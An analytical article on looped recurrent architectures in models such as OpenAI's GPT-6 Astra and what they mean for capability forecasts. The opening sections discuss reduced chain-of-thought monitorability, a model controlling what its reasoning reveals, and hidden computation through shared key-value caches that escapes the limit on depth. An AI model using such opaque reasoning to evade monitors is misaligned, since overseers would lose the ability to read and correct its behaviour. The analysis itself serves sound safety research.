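OpenAI reports a substantial decrease in how much people can learn from Astra's chain of thought. In its tests, a second model reads the reasoning and answers a question about Astra's behaviour, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. The second model did this less well for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra's reasoning was shorter and less informative, and sometimes almost absent. When Astra and Sol both wrote at length, the gap largely closed in three of the test settings but remained in two others.

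Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning much better than Sol or GPT-5.5 can. OpenAI asked the models to follow arbitrary rules while they reasoned, such as avoiding certain words. Astra followed the rule in 60.9 per cent of chains of thought that were 750 to 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5.

A model can reason in fewer tokens without looping. Raschka points out that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, uses 80 per cent more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and few people would conclude from this that Sol hides its reasoning. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and writes less. Pachocki also thinks chain-of-thought monitoring is getting harder for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture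 did not cause the increase.

That assurance does not cover Astra's improved ability to work without written reasoning, where extra depth should matter most. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the tasks Astra can complete this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by the time a person would need. OpenAI found that this ability and control over the chain of thought rose together, but does not explain why. Redwood Research considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

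A short loop can't be ruled out as a cause. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an experiment on open models in which the length of task they could complete without written reasoning doubled with every 1.3-fold increase in layers. If depth alone caused this, doubling the number of layers would increase task length roughly sixfold. But models with more layers usually differ in other ways too, the researchers have little confidence in the exact number, and repeating a layer helps less than adding a new one. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to compare looped and unlooped versions of Astra after the same training.

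The closest published experiment gave ambiguous results. Raschka describes a billion-parameter model that feeds its last internal state into the computation of the next token. Before instruction tuning, the model wrote shorter reasoning on mathematics problems without losing accuracy, but the difference disappeared after tuning.

### Could a short loop lead to longer ones?

Many of Astra's critics worry more about the precedent than about this model. Tech Brew reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, warned that recurrent depth could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI does not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

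Another concern is that OpenAI may have trained Astra with many passes and limited the number only when people use the model. The company could then raise the limit under competitive pressure without building a new model. Raising it would improve the model mainly if OpenAI had trained it with more passes than it now allows, because language models gain little beyond roughly the number of passes used in training.

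Long loops are also inefficient because each extra pass delays every token, whereas written reasoning lets a model take more steps only on questions that need them. Nanbeige's developers and Wang and colleagues preferred two passes, and the best result so far for a mixture of experts came with four or five. Huginn gained little from extra passes and did much worse than models that reasoned in text. These results come from models far smaller than Astra, and a better training method could change them, as the improvement from two useful passes to four or five shows.

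OpenAI has also set itself a limit, stating in the system card that it will not accept further loss of monitoring beyond some point without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It does not define that point or express it as a depth. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* asks companies to report the opaque serial depth of their models, have outsiders review it regularly, and publish a policy on designs that allow more hidden reasoning. The limit could weaken if written reasoning becomes uninformative for other reasons, because keeping models shallow would then offer less protection.

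Limiting the number of passes per token may also fail to limit hidden depth. The post *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* points out that if passes share keys and values to save memory, a token's early layers can read what earlier tokens computed in their late layers. Hidden computation can then continue from token to token, regardless of what the model writes.

*Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* creates such a path when it removes the delay. In its purest form of single-pass writing, the longest hidden path grows with the text, and the token at position 1,000 gets the same result as it would after about 1,000 passes. The small models tested appear not to use this extra depth, since their loss was almost the same as with two passes. But the method that makes looping practical to deploy could also allow far more hidden computation than the number of passes per token suggests.

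## What follows for forecasts of AI capability?

Most forecasters combine everything that makes training more productive into a single quantity, effective compute, without modeling the network's architecture. They then estimate how fast effective compute is growing and how much of it a given capability will require. In such a forecast, a saving from looping is one compute multiplier among many, so it matters only if it is large compared with the growth forecasters already expect.

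### Effective compute

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, defines effective compute as training compute times the compute multipliers that better algorithms provide. If a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, using methods that need a third as much compute as an earlier year's, the model's effective compute is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by that year's standard.

If training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance every eight months, as *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated, effective compute grows about 14-fold a year. This figure is very rough. Uncertainty in the halving time alone means it could be anywhere from 7-fold to 320-fold, and the data behind that estimate end in 2023.

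### Two measures of capability

Forecasters need a scale for capability to measure how much it improves with effective compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks to compare models tested on different ones. Its statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's capability by finding the values that best reproduce the scores. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Points are meaningful only within this scale, and equal increases are not necessarily equally useful.

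According to Epoch AI, the record on the index has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, while models that do not reason at length have improved by 6 points a year. Some pairs of models show how much of this difference comes from recursion through text. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The version trained to reason at length scored 144.8 and the other scored 139.0, a gap equal to about a year of progress at the slower rate.

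The second measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports it for well over a dozen models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, then fits a curve to each model's chance of success:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b).

Here t is the time a person needs, b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The tasks also suit AI better than most jobs, because they need little background knowledge and a program can score the result.

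Time horizons have grown exponentially, and the growth has sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at 210 days historically (3.3x growth a year), 185 days in 2024 (3.9x) and 135 days in 2025 (6.5x). By April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

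The time horizon has no reliable current value. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks cannot measure horizons above 16 hours. At a doubling time of four months, a model on GPT-5's trend would have passed that limit in July. Forecasts from late 2026 therefore rely more on the index and on measurements made inside the laboratories.

### Does Claude Fable 5.2 break the trend?

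Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It scored 174 on the index, five points more than GPT-6 Astra, the previous record holder. Bogaart and colleagues note that this is above the trend for reasoning models before Astra, but that it is "just one data point".

A straight line fitted to the published scores of the 13 record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 rises by 14 points a year and comes within about two points of each score. Extended to later dates, the line predicts 165 for Astra, which scored 169, and 168 for Fable 5.2. The line would not reach Fable 5.2's actual score until April 2027, five months after the model did.

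Two models in a row well above a line that had fitted closely are some evidence of a break. But each score is uncertain by about three points either way, and Epoch AI changed its scoring method in November, which moved the scores of strong models by about a point on average. Two models are also too few to tell whether the trend has become steeper or has shifted upwards once. The record rose by about 27 points a year between June and November. If that rate continued, the record would reach about 201 by November 2027. It would reach 188 after a single upward shift, and 182 if it returned to the old line.

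Evidence from inside Anthropic favours a steeper trend. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

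Including unreleased models changes this result substantially. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that from public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace, but that the internal models rule this out. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

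Such a break could have several causes. METR guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration because it does part of the research, though other factors probably contributed to the acceleration's start in late 2025. Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the Mythos jump might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain.

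Looping is a poor explanation for the six-point difference, because no public evidence shows that Anthropic uses it and the measured compute savings are too small. If the index rises by 14 points when effective compute grows 14-fold, each doubling adds about 3.7 points. The largest saving measured in *SMELT*, a 1.22-fold increase in effective compute, would then add only about one point.

The index has broken its trend before. Epoch AI estimates that its growth accelerated by 90 per cent in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40 per cent that October. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. The dates do not match perfectly,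 since o1 came out five months after the estimated break in the index. Still, this is the best example so far of recursive computation, in this case through text, changing the pace of measured progress.

### What a multiplier is worth in months

If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, a compute multiplier of M is worth

12 × ln M / ln g

months of growth. The next table applies this to *SMELT*'s 1.22 and to the two multipliers for Chen and colleagues' design, 1.6 in experiments at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.1 when Vegesna and Dahal extrapolate to 10²⁶. The last column shows how much the design's multiplier would grow each year, given that it rises as C^0.048.

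| Growth in training compute | Value of 1.22 (months) | Value of 1.6 (months) | Value of 3.1 (months) | Yearly growth of the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times a year | 1.6 | 3.8 | 9.0 | 7.5% |
| 5 times a year (Epoch AI, since 2020) | 1.5 | 3.5 | 8.4 | 8.0% |
| 3.9 times a year (Nesov, 2026 to 2028) | 1.8 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 6.7% |
| 2.2 times a year (Nesov, 2028 to 2031) | 3.0 | 7.2 | 17.2 | 3.9% |

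When training compute grows more slowly, a fixed compute saving equals more months of growth, but a multiplier that increases with scale also grows more slowly. With the larger exponent, a developer would make ten years of ordinary progress from training compute in about nine and a half years, regardless of how fast compute grows.

Even these figures overstate the benefit of looping, because the 1.6 and 3.1 are for a design without a loop. The multiplier of 0.58 for a simple loop in a dense model would set a developer back by about four months at fivefold annual growth.

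The table also leaves out other algorithmic progress. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, a 1.6-fold saving puts a developer only two months ahead, and a 3.1-fold saving five months. The trend of required compute halving every eight months already consists of discoveries like this one, and at that rate developers would normally find a 1.6-fold saving in five and a half months. Unless looping adds to the usual discoveries, it helps keep progress on trend and gives no reason to bring a forecast forward.

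### What loss and perplexity miss

All these multipliers are calculated from loss, which may understate the value of extra sequential computation. Suppose one token in a hundred depends on several steps of reasoning, and looping raises the model's probability for the right token there from 50 to 90 per cent. The average loss falls by only 0.006 nats. At 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, that is equivalent to 5 per cent more compute, or about ten days of growth. But if solving a problem requires getting ten such tokens right, the chance of solving it rises from 0.1 to 35 per cent.

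Real gains are much smaller. In experiments by Schwethelm and colleagues, four passes through a block were equivalent to 1.9 separate blocks on ordinary text and about 2.7 on questions about a passage. At the higher value, the four-pass model's compute multiplier rises from 0.58 to about 0.74, so an unlooped model would still have used the compute better. In *SMELT*, looped models did better on tests than their loss predicted, but nobody has measured a compute multiplier for hard reasoning problems over a wide range of budgets. Forecasts based on loss alone may therefore underestimate the benefit of looping by an unknown amount.

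The same weakness now matters for policy. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they suggested measuring this with perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 nats gives a perplexity of 7.4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

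Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

Recursive computation strengthens the first objection. A developer could improve a model's answers without changing its perplexity by training it to reason for longer or to call other models. Looping would lower perplexity a little, but perhaps improve performance on multi-step problems more. A limit on perplexity would therefore restrict pretraining more than it would restrict the forms of recursion that have added most to capability. The Epoch index captures gains from longer reasoning, though developers can tune models to benchmarks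 too.

### Three forecasts

The three meanings of a new scaling regime lead to different forecasts. The table shows how many points each would add to the Epoch index if the leading laboratories adopted the new method at the start and would otherwise have stayed on the current trend of 14 points a year. Each doubling of effective compute counts as 3.7 points.

| Meaning | Assumption | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
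|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier | 1.6 at every scale | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Growing multiplier | 3.1 at first, then 8% more each year | 6.4 | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| New quantity to scale | 8 extra points a year, as with reasoning models | 8 | 16 | depends on when gains level off |

**If looping gives a fixed multiplier**, capability arrives a few months early and then improves at the old rate. A constant ratio between looped and unlooped models at every compute budget would be a sign of this. A 2.5-point gain on the index could not confirm it, because that is smaller than the uncertainty in one model's score.

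**A growing multiplier** would look almost the same as a fixed one for years, because its growth adds only 0.4 points a year. Its first-year gain is about as large as Fable 5.2's lead over the old trend, but better data or a larger training run could also produce that lead. A direct comparison of designs would show much sooner whether the multiplier grows. If Chen and colleagues' exponents hold, their design should have a multiplier of 2.2 at 10²³ FLOP, while a fixed multiplier would still be 1.6. Training both designs at that size, each with its own tuning, would take a tiny fraction of the compute used to train a leading model.

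**A new quantity to scale** would change the slope of the index, and forecasters would have to track it separately from training compute. Looping would qualify if a model with fixed parameters kept improving as the number of passes through its layers rose tenfold or more, and if developers then raised that number with each release. So far, looped language models have stopped improving at roughly the number of passes used in training. Chain of thought met similar conditions in 2024. The trend of 14 points a year already includes the gains from chain of thought, so a forecaster who extends that trend and adds a bonus for reasoning counts those gains twice.

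The third forecast is also the hardest to extend, because a new quantity grows rapidly at first but slows once it uses a large share of all compute.

### Forecasts that rest on automated research

The most prominent recent forecasts rest on a different kind of recursion, in which AI speeds up AI research. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's findings to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. The two estimates directly give a similar figure, since 80 per cent of an extra 0.9 is an extra 0.72. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this speed-up puts the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario some of them published in 2025.

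They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50 per cent chance of reaching that point before 2029. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

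| Method | Predicted date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research AI automates | late 2027 |
| Extending the research speedup gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
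| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of them extend the same recent data from one company. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors. Even in the most aggressive version of their previous model, the chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November was less than 4 per cent. If METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is closer to the truth, AI's share of the speedup would be only about 1.3.

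None of these methods includes the number of loops or layers. An earlier version of the model also treated architecture as another source of effective compute. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that the group first used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for automated coding, but nobody knows which horizon would be long enough. The group came to prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and extrapolated the growth of uplift minus one. For example, an uplift of 1.5 would become 2 when the amount above one doubled, and 3 when it doubled again.

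In the original scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a leading company's models begin in March 2027 to pass their internal state from token to token, which lets them reason at length without writing the reasoning down. Automated researchers help make this discovery, so it is more a result of the acceleration than a cause of it. If Astra does use looping, a form of recursion arrived half a year earlier than in the scenario, but a much weaker one, because Astra's loop is short and runs within each token. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for such events when they published, but their median dates were later.

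Forecasters care more about automation because its effect is larger. A fixed multiplier of 1.6 brings progress forward once, by three and a half months. If automation raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times normal, a developer would gain that much every five months and be more than eight months ahead after a year.

Cotra estimates how much faster researchers must work for overall progress to double. Researchers improve algorithms but not the supply of chips. If better algorithms normally provide between half and two thirds of all progress, algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times, to allow for doubt about how much of the speedup is due to AI. Researchers also need compute for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the speedup in labour must be the square of the speedup in discoveries, or about 4 to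 9 times. Each discovery also makes the next one harder to find, which raises Cotra's estimate of the labour speedup to about 10 times. Anthropic employees informally report 12 times.

This arithmetic connects the two kinds of recursion. AI agents do much of that labour by reasoning at length in text and delegating work to other agents, so more efficient or better recursive computation would provide more labour from the same chips. But agents also compete with experiments for those chips, so every extra pass or token of reasoning has to be worth more than the experiment it replaces.

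### Would gains that depend on scale help with a fixed supply of chips?

A software intelligence explosion would occur if AI researchers improved algorithms so quickly that progress kept accelerating without many more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many models of it turn on one ratio:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research input.

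If r is above 1, doubling the research input more than doubles efficiency, and progress can be self-reinforcing rather than fading as it would with r below 1. Estimates of r based on past efficiency growth may be too high. If a method's advantage grows with training compute, part of its measured gain came from larger training runs, which would not be possible if compute stayed fixed.

Davidson illustrates the size of the error with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the gain from better algorithms appears to be 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company would have to train a model with the new algorithms on only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold. Davidson guesses that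 companies measure progress over such short periods, which would keep the error small. The error could be large if progress were measured over a thousandfold increase in compute.

The error would be smaller still for Chen and colleagues' design, whose multiplier rises by only about 5 per cent when compute triples. The same reasoning also limits how much a growing multiplier could add to an intelligence explosion. If training compute were fixed, the multiplier would stop growing, so it would help most while companies were still building larger clusters.

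### Reasons to expect slower progress

Google DeepMind's data do not show an acceleration like Anthropic's. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the company found no significant speedup in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment. A month later, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The difference between the laboratories may be real, or they may be measuring different things.

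Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but calculates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam also argues that maintaining the current pace takes exponentially more resources. The essay appeared in September, before METR's report and Fable 5.2, so its statement that there was no sign of runaway acceleration needs checking against newer data. Progress at a steady 1.9 times the old rate would not refute that statement, because runaway acceleration requires the rate to keep increasing.

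Ege Erdil still expected a longer wait after METR's report. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, a position between Erdil's and the AI Futures Project's.

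These forecasters disagree mainly about how much AI speeds up research and whether the speedup will compound. If they learned that every leading model had begun to loop two or four times, their dates would move by a few months at most. A loop that kept improving a general language model over hundreds of passes would matter much more, because developers could then increase capability by adding passes, a form of scaling that none of these forecasts includes.
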